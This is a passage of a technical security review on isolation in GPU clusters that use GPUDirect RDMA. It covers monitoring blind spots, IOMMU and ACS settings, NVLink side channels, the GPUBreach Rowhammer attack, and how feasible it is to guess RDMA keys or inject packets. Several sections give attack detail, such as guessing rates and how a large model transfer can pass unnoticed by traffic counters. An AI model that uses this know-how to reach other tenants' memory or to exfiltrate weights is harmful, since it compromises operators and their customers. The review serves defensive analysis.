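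A network card's traffic total reveals little about any one transfer. Baydamirli and Unat note that profilers relying on these totals cannot attribute traffic to a particular process or GPU. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. One 400-gigabit-per-second card can send that in 2.8 seconds, and the transfer would hardly show in a busy day's total. Counters are more useful where traffic should be low or absent, such as on a link that leaves the cluster.

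An operator could recover more of these checks and records by giving up kernel bypass. *CoRD* (2023) presents an RDMA design that puts the kernel back on the data path, where it can enforce security policy. It argues that, of the several techniques that make networking fast, kernel bypass contributes the least. This design would restore a record of each request from the CPU, but the payload would still skip host memory, and requests that the GPU writes directly to the network card would still avoid the kernel.

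### The 2021 Air Force study

The most detailed measurements of visibility on this kind of hardware come from a second thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology. Hintze (2021), in *InfiniBand Network Monitoring*, connected two workstations with a 100-gigabit cable. Each had a BlueField card, a DPU with 16 Arm processor cores and its own Linux system. Hintze sent test traffic at fixed rates for 120 seconds at a time, five times for each tool and rate, and counted the packets that each monitoring tool lost. A tool passed if it captured at least 80% of the traffic without changing the network's bandwidth by more than 5%. (A weaker requirement, for identifying what was on the network, needed only 10%.)

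Wireshark and tcpdump ran on the host. Hintze got the best results with ntopng, a program that collected summaries of the traffic, called flow records, from the card.

| Traffic rate | Lost by Wireshark | Lost by tcpdump | Lost by ntopng with the card's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | 3.1% | 7.4% | 1.3% |
| 3 Gbps | 33.3% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 5 Gbps | 54.9% | 43.6% | 1.4% |
| 10 Gbps | 76.5% | 53.0% | 1.4% |
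| 25 Gbps | 90.0% | 70.8% | 2.6% |

The capture tools caused nearly all of their own losses. Without them, the receiving host dropped about one packet in 20,000 at worst. (The thesis gives this as 0.5%, a hundred times what its packet counts imply.)

Moving the capture tools onto the card gave worse results. With hardware offload on, only the first packet of a connection passed through the card's processors. The card's hardware forwarded the rest, so they bypassed the card's software as well as the host's. With offload off, tcpdump on the card lost at least 98% of packets even at 1 gigabit per second. When Hintze copied all traffic to a separate port for inspection, bandwidth never exceeded 5 gigabits per second.

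*InfiniBand Network Monitoring* (Hintze, Graham and colleagues, 2022), a shorter version published as a book chapter, concludes that running RDMA over Ethernet can restore the visibility that InfiniBand lacks. Its experiments do not support such a broad conclusion. The test program, iperf, sent ordinary TCP/IP traffic, which the kernels at both ends had to process. A capture on the card contained some RoCE packets, but the loss figures are for the TCP/IP traffic. They measure how well the tools keep up when the kernel handles the packets, so they do not contradict Mireles's finding about kernel bypass. The experiments also involved no GPU.

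The comparison between tools is also uneven. A flow record lists only the two endpoints and the amount of traffic, and takes much less work to produce than a copy of every packet. Hintze did find packet contents in capture files from ntopng, which can record traffic for set intervals, but continuous flow records don't contain them.

Cards have become faster and gained functions since 2021. Hintze's card could not encrypt traffic with IPsec in hardware. *RoCE BALBOA*, the prototype card from 2025, adds encryption and packet inspection at 100 gigabits per second, and BlueField-3 supports up to 400, according to Zhu and colleagues. The gap has widened on the host. A server with eight 400-gigabit cards can send 128 times as much as Hintze's fastest test, and GPU-initiated networking can now also remove the log of requests.

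### How much did anyone inspect before?

The table of lost checkpoints compares the checks possible now with those possible on the old route. It does not show how often operators used the old checks, so the practical loss may be smaller than the list suggests. Hintze's results support this. At 25 gigabits per second, a quarter of the link's capacity, tcpdump lost 71% of the packets even though all of them went through the kernel. Mireles found that the host security tools that did work on InfiniBand could slow the network considerably. On InfiniBand, there was also little left for GPUDirect RDMA to remove except a staging buffer that would have taken substantial resources to scan.

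This evidence shows what the tools could do, not what operators did, and it depends partly on which tools were chosen. Hintze notes that newer versions of PF_RING, the capture library that ntopng uses, are supposed to handle up to 100 gigabits per second, so tcpdump's losses do not reflect a hard limit for software on the host.

The argument is convincing for continuous inspection of content but much weaker for firewalls and audit logs, which do not need to read the payload. A firewall can refuse a connection at its first packet, and logging each connection takes little processing at any speed. RDMA causes the loss of these firewall checks and log entries, so they would still be missing if an operator turned GPUDirect off.

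Partial inspection can also be useful. A tool that captures one packet in ten could still detect a transfer of many gigabytes, and an investigator who takes a snapshot of host memory after an alarm does not need to keep up with the network. With GPUDirect RDMA, neither method captures the payload. An operator can make the payload available again by blocking the registration of GPU memory and staging transfers through host memory. The slower transfers may be acceptable for one suspicious job, but the operator has to make the change before the data moves.

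## What separates devices and tenants inside one server?

When data skips host memory, hardware on the bus has to stop one tenant's network card from reaching another tenant's GPU. The IOMMU checks the addresses that devices use, but it sits beside the CPU and can check only the requests that arrive there. Access Control Services (ACS), a set of options in PCIe switches and root ports, determine which requests must go through the IOMMU. Direct transfers are fastest when they bypass it, so administrators often have to choose between faster transfers and having the IOMMU check them.

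### How the IOMMU and ACS confine a device

Each PCIe request carries an identifier for the device that sent it. The IOMMU uses the identifier to select that device's translation table and blocks requests to any address not in the table. The host can therefore assign a device to a virtual machine and put only that machine's addresses in the device's table.

A PCIe switch routes requests by address. If a network card sends a request to the BAR window of a GPU below the same switch, the switch can deliver it without involving the IOMMU. ACS can prevent this. Its request redirect option makes the switch send such requests up to the root complex, and completion redirect does the same for the data a read returns. Source validation rejects requests whose identifier does not belong to the port they came from. Without this check, a device could send requests under another device's identifier and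 use that device's translation table.

Linux sorts devices into IOMMU groups. *Fix BUG_ON in vfio_iommu_group_notifier()* (Lu, 2022) describes a group as the smallest isolation boundary for DMA, because its members can reach each other's registers directly. VFIO, the Linux framework that assigns devices to virtual machines, does not split a group between two owners.

*Fix incorrect iommu_groups with PCIe ACS* (Gunthorpe, 2025) showed that Linux wrongly put two devices below a switch in separate IOMMU groups even when ACS was off on both of their ports. VFIO could then give the devices to different virtual machines, although each could reach the other's memory window. Gunthorpe called this "a serious failure for the VFIO security model". ACS controls the requests a device sends, not those it receives, so a device whose port has loose settings can reach a neighbour whose port has strict ones.

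Gunthorpe's proposed patches put such devices in one group. In *iommu*, the patch for switches, Gunthorpe expected groups on existing systems to grow, which would force some people who had turned ACS off to turn it back on. On a kernel without the fix, devices in separate groups may not be isolated from each other, so an operator also needs to check the ACS settings.

### One switch, two GPUs and two network cards

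Suppose tenant A uses GPU 1 and card 1, tenant B uses GPU 2 and card 2, and all four devices sit below one PCIe switch. The table, derived from the rules above, shows what card 1 can reach by DMA. The last row uses address translation services (ATS), which let the card look up an address once and then send data directly.

| Setting | Other devices that card 1 can reach | Main memory that card 1 can reach | Route from card 1 to GPU 1 |
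|---|---|---|---|
| ACS off, IOMMU off | GPU 1, GPU 2 and card 2 | All of it | Through the switch |
| ACS off, IOMMU on | GPU 1, GPU 2 and card 2 | What the IOMMU allows | Through the switch |
| ACS redirection on, IOMMU on | GPU 1 | What the IOMMU allows | Up to the root complex and back |
| ACS redirection on, IOMMU on, ATS on | GPU 1, if the card obeys the rules | What the IOMMU allows, on the same condition | Through the switch, after a lookup |

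The same holds for the other three devices. GPU 1, for example, can reach tenant B's GPU and card in the first two rows. With ACS off, the IOMMU still protects main memory but does not protect the devices from each other. Redirection with the IOMMU off would be a poor combination, because requests would take the longer route and nothing would check them at the end of it.

How much this matters depends on who chooses the addresses. On a server without virtual machines, the host's kernel drivers give the card its bus addresses, so an ordinary program cannot point the card at GPU 2. The loose settings then matter mainly if the card's firmware or the kernel is faulty or compromised. If one tenant rents the whole server, there is no other tenant's GPU to reach. But if each tenant runs a virtual machine with direct control of a card, the tenant's own kernel supplies the addresses, and the protections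 in the first two rows no longer separate the tenants.

### The cost of the detour

In *ATS vs IOMMU-regroup*, Yan measured RDMA writes with H100 GPU memory and a ConnectX-7 card. With both devices below the same switch and no virtual machine, turning on ACS redirection cut the rate from about 390 gigabits per second to about 85, a drop of nearly four fifths.

The trip through the CPU explains only part of the loss. When Yan used a GPU and a card that shared a CPU but not a switch, the data had to go through the CPU anyway, and the rate was about 255. Sending data up from a switch and back down to the same switch was much slower. The hardware also matters. In a second set of results, turning ACS off raised the rate only from 85 to about 120.

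Setup guides therefore recommend turning the redirection off. NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting*, part of the NCCL documentation, warns that it can cause "a significant performance reduction or even a hang". For servers without virtual machines, NVIDIA suggests disabling ACS in the switches. On some systems, an administrator can do this by disabling I/O virtualization in the server's firmware. AMD's *Troubleshooting for common GPU cluster networking issues* also recommends disabling ACS.

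These remedies remove different amounts of protection. Disabling I/O virtualization turns off the IOMMU, so devices can also reach all of main memory. NVIDIA's sample script leaves the IOMMU alone but clears every ACS option, including source validation, on every device that has them. Yan lists a narrower method, a Linux setting that turns off redirection for chosen devices and puts them in one group. An operator could use it for a GPU and a card that belong to the same tenant.

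Virtual machines need ACS, according to NVIDIA's guide. Turning it off did not help Yan's virtual machine, where the rate stayed at 85 with either setting. This is probably because a card in a virtual machine uses the virtual machine's own addresses, which the switch cannot match to the GPU, so its requests still go up to the IOMMU for translation.

### What ATS adds, and what it trusts

ATS lets the card get the translation in advance. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Alibaba Stellar*, describe how this works on the servers of the cloud provider Alibaba:

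1. A program in a container or virtual machine registers a buffer, and its driver gives the card the buffer's address as the virtual machine knows it.
2. When the card needs the buffer, it asks the IOMMU for the real bus address.
3. The IOMMU returns an address only if the host has mapped it for that device.
4. The card stores the answer in a cache and sends its request with the real address, marked as already translated.

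An ACS option called direct translated peer-to-peer lets the switch send marked requests straight to the GPU while still redirecting unmarked ones. In Yan's virtual machine, turning on ATS and this option raised the rate from 85 to 390 gigabits per second, the same as without a virtual machine.

The full settings for virtual machines in NVIDIA's *Appendix* on ATS and ACS enable source validation, both kinds of redirection, upstream forwarding and direct translated peer-to-peer. They disable translation blocking, which would reject marked requests. ATS is off by default on NVIDIA's cards, so an operator has to enable it on each card and restart the host. The ACS settings are lost when the host restarts, so the host has to reapply them every time.

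With ATS, the operator has to trust the card. The switch cannot check whether a marked address came from the IOMMU, and the IOMMU normally accepts marked requests without translating them again. A card with faulty or malicious firmware could therefore mark any address and reach another tenant's GPU or main memory. A tenant who controls only the card's queues should not be able to do this, because the card's hardware and firmware apply the mark, but the operator must prevent the tenant from replacing that firmware.

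When the host takes a buffer away from a virtual machine, the card also has to delete its cached translation for that buffer. The IOMMU sends the card a request to do this, and a card that failed to comply would keep its access. With redirection and no ATS, the IOMMU would block the card's next request to the buffer by itself.

IBM uses ATS in Vela, a cloud system for training language models. In *Vela*, Mohan, Walkup and colleagues (2025) describe ATS as a workaround for the security requirement that ACS enforces, with the first lookup serving as the check. They ran the system on A100 GPUs for about two and a half years. With around 1,500 GPUs, it reached about 80% of ideal throughput when training a 50-billion-parameter model. The result shows that tenants' virtual machines can keep ACS on and still train large models efficiently. The researchers did not test what a misbehaving card could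 reach.

One card can appear on the bus as several devices, called virtual functions, which the host can give to different tenants. Each virtual function needs an entry in the PCIe switch to use direct transfers. Alibaba found that a switch in one of its server models had room for only 32 entries, which limited the whole server to 32 virtual functions with direct transfers. Lu and colleagues wanted to run more than 100 containers on such servers.

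Their replacement, Stellar, does not use virtual functions. Its card records whether each registered address belongs to main memory or a GPU, and can skip the repeated lookups for GPU memory. Alibaba has used it for more than a year on its own 400-gigabit cards. Since the tenants' virtual devices no longer have separate identities on the bus, the IOMMU probably cannot distinguish their requests. The card and the host's software would then have to keep the tenants separate, which makes the card even more important to security.

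### NVIDIA's design for Grace Blackwell

The Grace CPU in NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell servers does not support ATS. NVIDIA's *Platform Software and Configuration* explains that the ConnectX-8 network card instead has a DMA feature called the Data Direct Interface. This interface appears as a separate PCIe function, in a different PCIe tree from the card's main function.

The card has one connection for control and another for GPU data. In NVIDIA's example server, a GB300, the Data Direct function sits below the same switch as the GPU, so the data does not have to pass through the CPU chip. NVIDIA's *Networking Linux Kernel Patch Support for ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9* describes the function as a "side DMA engine" meant to avoid bandwidth bottlenecks at the CPU. To use it, the card's driver must create a memory key with a Data Direct option set, and the ordinary checks on that key still apply.

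This design no longer works with the old advice to turn ACS off everywhere. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Testing* specifies different settings for each type of port on servers without virtual machines:

| ACS option | Switch port to a GPU | Switch port to a Data Direct Interface | Grace root port above a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | On | On | Off |
| Request redirect | On | Off | On |
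| Completion redirect | Off | On | On |
| Upstream forwarding | On | On | On |

ACS applies to traffic that a device sends, so these settings treat the two directions differently. A request from the Data Direct Interface can go straight to the GPU, and so can the reply on its way back. Requests that the GPU starts, including any to the card, must go up to the CPU, where the IOMMU can check them.

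The card still has unchecked access to any GPU that shares its switch, but the server's layout limits the possible damage. In NVIDIA's example, the four GPUs are in four separate PCIe domains, each with one Data Direct function, so each function can directly reach only one GPU. The same settings would protect less in the earlier example, where GPU 1 and GPU 2 shared a switch.

NVIDIA (2025) first published this guidance on 16 July 2025 and has since revised the ACS settings. Some older versions of NVIDIA's server operating system include a package, nvidia-acs-disable, that forces ACS off. NVIDIA now tells administrators to remove it and use a tool that generates and checks the settings for each port. An operator who copies an old setup script to a new server could undo the new design.

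Data Direct is on by default for the whole card but off for virtual functions. The operator has to enable it separately for each virtual function, and can therefore decide tenant by tenant whether to allow direct access. The feature depends on finer ACS controls added in Linux 6.11 and driver support added in Linux 6.12.

### When Linux allows a direct transfer

Linux has its own rules for whether two devices may exchange data directly. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *PCI Peer-to-Peer DMA Support*, the kernel examines the path between the devices and applies three rules:

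- If the path stays within PCIe switches, the kernel always allows the transfer.
- If the path reaches the CPU's host bridge, the kernel blocks the transfer by default, because the PCIe specification does not define how the CPU should forward it.
- If the CPU is on a list of hardware known to forward such traffic correctly, the kernel allows the transfer between any two PCIe devices.

The Linux kernel documentation calls two devices "compatible" if they are behind the same root port or if both of their host bridges are on the kernel's list of those known to work. According to an earlier edition, the kernel allowed only devices behind the same PCI bridge. It has become more permissive as developers have confirmed which CPUs work.

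These rules test whether the data will arrive, regardless of which tenant owns the devices, so the kernel would allow a transfer between card 1 and GPU 2 in the earlier example if a driver requested it. The IOMMU, ACS and the drivers' own permission checks keep tenants separate. The rules also apply only to drivers that use the kernel's peer-to-peer functions. The nvidia-peermem route gets its addresses through NVIDIA's own functions, so the kernel may not apply the same test there.

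Under the kernel's dma-buf rules, a driver that shares device memory must notify every driver using it before the memory goes away, and all mappings must end before removal finishes. This notification serves the same purpose as the callback in NVIDIA's older functions. Linux 6.12 added an option to revoke dma-buf memory that an RDMA card has registered.

### Virtual machines and shared GPUs

The simplest way to give a GPU to a virtual machine (VM) is passthrough, in which the VM controls the whole device and the IOMMU restricts the device's DMA. Vela's VMs get whole GPUs this way, together with virtual functions of the network cards. The tenant's programs run nearly as fast as they would on a server without VMs.

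Passthrough also exposes the host to whatever the tenant does to the device. Mohan and colleagues crashed the hypervisor, the host software that runs the virtual machines, by sending random inputs to passthrough devices from inside a virtual machine. Such a crash stops every tenant on the server, but it does not by itself give access to another tenant's data.

The host also can no longer monitor the GPU through NVIDIA's kernel driver, which now runs inside the virtual machine. Almost every tool for running GPUs on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, is designed to work with a driver on the host, according to the programme's summary of KubeFM's *GPU Containers as a Service* (2026), an interview with the engineer Landon Clipp. Clipp therefore had to scan the PCIe bus to make GPUs visible to Kubernetes. The setup records also move into the tenant's kernel, as they do with a passthrough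 network card.

Several tenants can also share one GPU. NVIDIA's vGPU software divides it into virtual GPUs in one of two ways. With time-slicing, the tenants take turns on the processors. With Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), the hardware splits the GPU into partitions, each with its own processors and memory.

NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA and GPUDirect Storage* lists support for GPUDirect RDMA on both kinds, if the physical GPU supports virtual functions. The guest system must run Linux, the network card must be a ConnectX-5 or newer, and the hypervisor must be a supported version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux, Ubuntu or VMware vSphere. A network card can therefore write directly into a tenant's share of a GPU.

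The list establishes compatibility and contains no test of isolation. With virtual functions, the IOMMU can keep a separate table for each virtual GPU. But all the tenants' data is in the memory of one device, and the IOMMU does not check what happens inside that device, so the GPU's own page tables and partitions have to keep each tenant's memory separate.

### NVLink between tenants

NVLink traffic between GPUs does not pass through PCIe switches, so ACS and the IOMMU do not control it. If a server with eight GPUs serves two tenants, the operator has to partition NVLink separately.

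Clipp's platform does this with Fabric Manager, NVIDIA's program for configuring the switches that connect NVLinks. It runs in the operator's trusted virtual machine, where tenants cannot control it. Supermicro servers and NVIDIA's DGX systems are wired differently, so the setup has to be adapted for each. Clipp's account describes how one engineer built such a platform but does not measure how well the partitions isolate tenants.

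Even if a tenant cannot read another's GPU memory, shared links can reveal what the other tenant is doing. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) tested two older systems, a DGX-1 with eight P100 GPUs and Google Cloud servers with V100 GPUs. It found that information leaks through the delays another program's traffic causes on a shared link, and through GPU performance counters that include other users' traffic.

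They first measured how quickly two cooperating programs on different GPUs could pass messages by creating such delays. On the V100 system, the rate was 70.59 kilobits per second, with 4.78% errors. At that rate, copying a 140-gigabyte model would take about half a year, but a short encryption key would take a fraction of a second. Because the sending program must cooperate, the method can get around a block on communication between the two programs but can't read an unwilling tenant's data.

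Zhang and colleagues then had a program identify which of 18 workloads, including molecular simulations and neural network training, an uninvolved program was running. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of its identifications that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds, and has a maximum of 100%.

| Test on V100 GPUs | Delays only | Delays and counters |
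|---|---|---|
| 18 programs, running on 2 GPUs | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| 18 programs, running on 8 GPUs | 73.4% | 85.4% |
| 50 animated characters, rendered on 2 GPUs | 86.9% | 91.6% |

In another test, Zhang and colleagues spied on one virtual machine from another and identified the animated characters with a score of 88.57%. Each virtual machine had two GPUs, and an NVLink connected one GPU in the first to one in the second. Neither machine was using the link, but the counters on the spying machine's GPU still changed with the other machine's activity. Both virtual machines ran inside a single server the team had rented, so the test shows a leak between virtual machines on that hardware, but not between two Google Cloud customers.

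Blocking the counters only partly prevents the leak. Without them, Zhang and colleagues could still recognize the characters from delays alone, with a score above 83%. When they could read the counters only once a second, they still scored above 40%, compared with 2% for random guessing. Blocking the counters should work better between virtual machines, where they report no leak through delays. But NVIDIA's restriction on the counters is part of the GPU driver, and cloud customers can often install an older driver without it, so the operator would have to enforce the block outside the tenant's machine.

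The tests cover only the first two generations of NVLink and none of the switches that connect GPUs in newer servers. They do not show whether Fabric Manager's partitions would stop the leak. The spying program detected the size and timing of transfers between GPUs, but not their content. The tests also did not attack GPUDirect RDMA or involve a network card.

### GPUBreach: a GPU that gets past the IOMMU

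*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a more serious failure, in which an unprivileged program on a GPU gained control of the GPU's memory and then of the host, even though the IOMMU was on.

The attack starts with Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips in which repeatedly accessing some rows can change bits in neighbouring rows. Lin and colleagues used it to alter the GPU's page tables, which control what memory each program can reach. Their program could then read and write all of the GPU's memory, including other users' data. In one test on a GPU that two users shared by taking turns, it recovered the secret key in 44 of 1,000 runs of a cryptographic exchange. In another, changing one instruction in a standard library reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers from 57–80% to about 0.1%.

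The program reached the host through memory that the IOMMU allows the GPU to write to. NVIDIA's kernel driver keeps buffers there for messages from the GPU, and it used some values in those messages without checking them. False values caused the driver to write outside its buffer, which gave the attacker administrator rights on the host. Lin and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already learned certain kernel addresses by other means. The IOMMU worked as designed, but it cannot check whether the data a device writes to a permitted address is safe for the driver to use.

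The full attack has narrow hardware requirements. Lin and colleagues carried it out on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory, with error correction turned off. They found two cloud providers that offered the A6000 or the related A4000 with error correction off by default. On a laptop RTX 3080 and a server L4, Rowhammer flipped no bits, so they simulated the flips to test the step from GPU to host. That step worked with driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05.

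Most large AI servers use GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to Lin and colleagues, nobody has yet demonstrated Rowhammer on such GPUs. Whether the attack would work under MIG or confidential computing is unknown. Error correction makes it harder, but attacks on CPU memory have sometimes defeated this protection. Turning it on also reduces usable memory by about 6% and speed by up to 10% on these GPUs.

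The most direct defence for the host is to change the driver so that it copies each message from the GPU into memory the GPU cannot write, then checks the values there before using them. This would block the route to the host even if an attacker found another way to control the GPU. Keeping page tables away from ordinary data in GPU memory would make the first step of the attack harder. Lin and colleagues reported the attack to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer.

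GPUBreach does not use or attack GPUDirect RDMA and would work on a machine without a network card. But it weakens an assumption behind the loose ACS settings, that the devices below a switch can be trusted. In principle, an attacker-controlled GPU could send requests to any neighbour the switch lets it reach, and with ACS off, those requests would not reach the IOMMU. Lin and colleagues did not test this. The Grace Blackwell settings would send such requests up to the CPU, whereas the NCCL guide's script would let them go directly to the neighbour.

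## What stops another machine on the network from reaching GPU memory?

A request from another server reaches GPU memory only if the receiving network card accepts it. The card checks each request by comparing numbers in the packet with numbers in its tables. The IOMMU adds little protection because it has to let the card use every GPU page that a program has registered, and it cannot identify which remote machine is behind a request.

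### What a packet has to match

Suppose tenant A has registered a GPU buffer, and tenant B's server sends an RDMA write to it across an InfiniBand network. The table lists the checks on the packet in the order they occur. Its description of the checks inside the network card draws on *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), a security study of RDMA and networked storage.

| Check | What has to match | Who sets it | Where the check happens |
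|---|---|---|---|
| Partition key | A 15-bit partition number, plus one bit for the type of membership | The subnet manager | The receiving card and, if the operator enables it, the switch |
| Queue pair | A 24-bit connection number and the sender's network address | The card picks the number when a program creates the queue pair | The receiving card |
| Sequence number | The 24-bit number the card expects next | Software at the two ends, during setup | The receiving card |
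| Protection domain | The queue pair and the registration have to be in the same group | The receiving program | The receiving card |
| Remote key | A 32-bit number | The card and its driver, at registration | The receiving card |
| Address range | The whole request has to fall inside the registered buffer | The receiving program, at registration | The receiving card |
| Access rights | Permission for remote reads or remote writes | The receiving program, at registration | The receiving card |

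The subnet manager, the program that configures an InfiniBand network, assigns each port to one or more partitions. The membership bit makes a port a full or limited member of a partition, and two limited members cannot exchange packets. If an operator makes a storage server a full member and the tenants' servers limited members, every tenant can reach the storage but not another tenant.

A program cannot put an arbitrary partition number in a packet. According to NVIDIA's security guide for InfiniBand, it can only pick an entry from the card's partition table, and changing that table requires a separate management key. At the lowest of the key's several protection levels, a port reveals the key to anyone who requests the port's details, so an operator who relies on partitions has to choose a stricter level.

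RoCE packets also have a partition key field, but RoCE has no subnet manager. Operators generally use ordinary Ethernet virtual networks to separate tenants instead.

The protection domain is the only item in the table with no corresponding field in the packet. A program creates the domain early in setup, and slides from the Netdev conference describe it as the container for every later queue pair and registration. If tenant B presents tenant A's remote key over its own legitimate connection to the server, the card rejects the request, provided the server put the two tenants in different domains.

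Xing, Hsu and colleagues point out in *Bedrock* that the receiving application gets no notice when the card drops a request that fails a check. InfiniBand cards and switches can alert the subnet manager to some violations, so an operator is more likely to notice an attack there than in the application.

### Keys that work like passwords

NVIDIA describes InfiniBand's keys as "access tokens" that play no part in cryptographic operations. The remote key is like a password that the sender includes, unencrypted, in its requests. Anyone who can read the traffic can copy it, along with the connection number and the current sequence number. Xing and colleagues note that the standard software for setting up RDMA connections also exchanges these values over unencrypted TCP, although an application can use its own secure channel.

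NVIDIA builds the remote-key check into the card's silicon, and its guide states that nobody can disable it, even from a compromised root account on the host. The check does not stop an attacker with root access to tenant A's server, who can read the keys from the program's memory. It is more useful against other machines, because root access to tenant B's server does not disable any check on tenant A's card. That access does let the attacker forge packets, though, and whether they succeed depends on how hard the numbers are to guess.

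### The arithmetic of guessing

Taranov and colleagues sent 2²⁴ packets, one for every possible sequence number, in 1.6 seconds from a single 25-gigabit card. That is about 10.5 million packets per second. If each number were uniformly random and an attacker could try values at that rate without any penalty, the search would take this long:

| Number | Possible values | Average tries | Average time |
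|---|---|---|---|
| Partition key | 32,768 | 16,384 | 1.6 milliseconds |
| Sequence number | 16.8 million | 8.4 million | 0.8 seconds |
| Remote key | 4.3 billion | 2.1 billion | 3.4 minutes |

A 15-bit partition number is far too short to be a secret, so partitions are useful only because the card and the switch restrict which numbers a server can send or receive. But any program can put any value for the remote key in a request. With unlimited guessing, an attacker could find even a random 32-bit key within minutes. If 1,000 registered buffers were open to the attacker, finding the first valid key would take about 4.3 million guesses, or 0.4 seconds.

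A wrong guess at a remote key breaks the connection, and the attacker has to reconnect before trying again. Timings in *NeVerMore* give a rough idea of the delay. In a test that set up connections one after another and sent 128 packets on each, 2²⁴ packets took 124 seconds, or 0.95 milliseconds per connection. (The paper also gives seven microseconds for setting up a connection, which does not fit that total.) At one guess per connection, finding a single random key would take about two billion guesses, or 24 days, on average. Reconnecting to a real server would be slower because the server has to take part, and that many broken connections should be easy to notice.

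The penalty can also help an attacker, because anyone who manages to insert a bad request into another tenant's connection breaks that connection. A wrong sequence number does not break the connection, so an attacker can try every possible number.

All of this assumes random keys. Tsai and Zhang (2019), in *A Double-Edged Sword*, registered 5,000 memory regions on each of three generations of Mellanox cards, ConnectX-3, -4 and -5, and found clear patterns in the keys. The first 500 keys increased in sequence. An attacker who knew the key was one of 500 would need 250 guesses on average. At 0.95 milliseconds per guess, this takes about a quarter of a second, so the penalty for a wrong guess hardly matters.

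### ReDMArk and what followed

Most later defences build on *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021), a study presented at USENIX Security. In a workshop talk, Taranov (2021) summarised it as ten vulnerabilities, six working attacks and eight mitigations.

Six of the ten weaknesses in the list that Taranov and Rothenberger published with their code make some value easier to predict:

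- Remote keys contain too little randomness.
- The key generator starts from the same state each time.
- All users of a card share one key generator.
- Memory regions get consecutive addresses.
- Queue pair numbers count upwards.
- Sequence numbers start from a fixed value.

The other four are the lack of encryption and authentication, poor attack detection, programs that put every connection in one protection domain, and implicit on-demand paging, which can open a program's whole address space to the card. The attacks included inserting packets into someone else's connection, reading or writing memory without permission, and using up the card's resources.

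Xing and colleagues report tests in which an attacker could run through every sequence number in 10 seconds on Mellanox cards and 23 seconds on Broadcom cards. Each new remote key on the Broadcom cards was exactly 256 higher than the one before. One or two attacking machines could cut other clients' read speed by a factor of eight to ten.

The packet insertion in *ReDMArk* needed administrator rights on the attacking machine. A year later, *NeVerMore* showed that an attacker who shares a card with the victim does not need them. An RDMA packet contains the receiver's queue pair number but not the sender's, so the receiving card cannot distinguish two programs that send from the same address. The sending card also let a second program set up a connection to a destination that another program was already using. The protection domain does not stop this attack, because the forged packet appears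 to belong to the victim's own connection. Taranov and colleagues examined 31 cards of five models, including the ConnectX-6 Dx, and all of them assigned queue pair numbers in sequence from a low starting value.

Their preferred fix adds four bytes to each packet for the sender's queue pair number, which requires a change to the standard. Firmware could instead refuse a second local connection to the same destination. That would slow setup and could reveal which destinations other users are connected to.

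An attacker on a different machine also has to take over the victim's network address. On RoCE, an administrator can simply assign that address to another card. InfiniBand should be stricter, since only the subnet manager is supposed to assign addresses and, according to NVIDIA's guide, the switch or card blocks attempts to change them. But Taranov and colleagues changed the address of every port they tried on their own InfiniBand cluster. The subnet manager corrected each change, but sometimes took several seconds, long enough to start inserting packets.

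### What vendors have changed

NVIDIA's network cards now have a firewall that stops a host from sending the management packets the subnet manager uses, which would probably prevent the address change. According to NVIDIA's release notes, even the older ConnectX-4 Lx has received it. A provider that rents out whole servers also has to turn on Secure Host, because otherwise a tenant with root access could switch the firewall off.

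Linux has also closed some gaps. Gunthorpe (2023), in *Please pull RDMA subsystem changes*, announced a fix for a missing check on queue keys, which protect datagrams, a type of RDMA traffic without fixed connections. The omission dated from the original 2005 code and allowed "some significant issues". *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) notes that datagrams support only ordinary sending and receiving, so this gap did not by itself expose GPU memory to remote reads and writes.

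According to NVIDIA, Linux 6.17 requires a network privilege inside containers for several RDMA operations, including changes to queue pairs. The technique in *NeVerMore* relied on ordinary users being able to configure queue pairs, so this requirement may restrict the technique, depending on which changes now need the privilege.

None of these changes makes remote keys random, and there is limited room for randomness because part of each key is an index that the card uses to find the registration. Kovalyov's (2019) patch to the Linux driver for Mellanox cards, *IB/mlx5*, treats the index as a separate part of the key, and NVIDIA (2023) added an option to the ConnectX-7 firmware that reserves a range of indexes for special use. An operator can check how predictable a particular card's keys are by registering a few thousand buffers and comparing their keys, as Tsai and Zhang did.

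### From ordinary memory to GPU memory

These experiments all used ordinary host memory. Tsai and Zhang list GPUDirect among the technologies at risk but did not test it. How much of the evidence applies to GPU buffers depends on where each weakness lies.

The weaknesses in connection numbers, sequence numbers and remote keys should apply fully to GPU memory. The network card checks all three before it looks up where the buffer is, and it issues the same kind of key for GPU memory as for main memory. Packets also omit the sender's number for both types of memory.

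It is less clear how easy the address of a GPU buffer is to guess. Xing and colleagues consider the addresses of RDMA buffers in main memory trivial to guess, because the randomization that protects ordinary programs does not cover them. CUDA assigns GPU buffer addresses by its own rules, so whether they are predictable would need to be tested separately. On-demand paging probably does not apply to GPU memory, since GPUDirect RDMA relies on NVIDIA's driver to pin the pages in advance.

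An attack on GPU memory would also have different consequences from one on main memory. In main memory, an attacker who can write to a page of program code may be able to take over the program. Registered GPU buffers are more likely to contain model weights, training updates or the intermediate results of users' requests. Reading them would leak valuable data, and changing them could spoil a training run without causing a crash.

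GPU-initiated networking creates another exposure because the GPU needs the remote keys, which in NCCL cover the buffers of every other process. An attacker who could read one GPU's memory, as in the GPUBreach experiments, might find the keys to every other GPU in the job without having to guess them. This is an inference from the two designs, and nobody has demonstrated it.

### Narrower and shorter access

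A larger registered buffer is easier for an attacker to hit by guessing addresses. Typical 64-bit systems use 48-bit addresses, so a random address falls inside a 64 GiB buffer once in 4,096 tries, but inside a 1 MiB buffer only once in 268 million. If both the address and the key were random, and each wrong guess took 0.95 milliseconds, finding the 64 GiB buffer would take more than 500 years. Splitting it into many small buffers would not change that figure, because there would be more valid keys to find but a smaller target behind each. It would, however, reduce how much memory one leaked key exposes.

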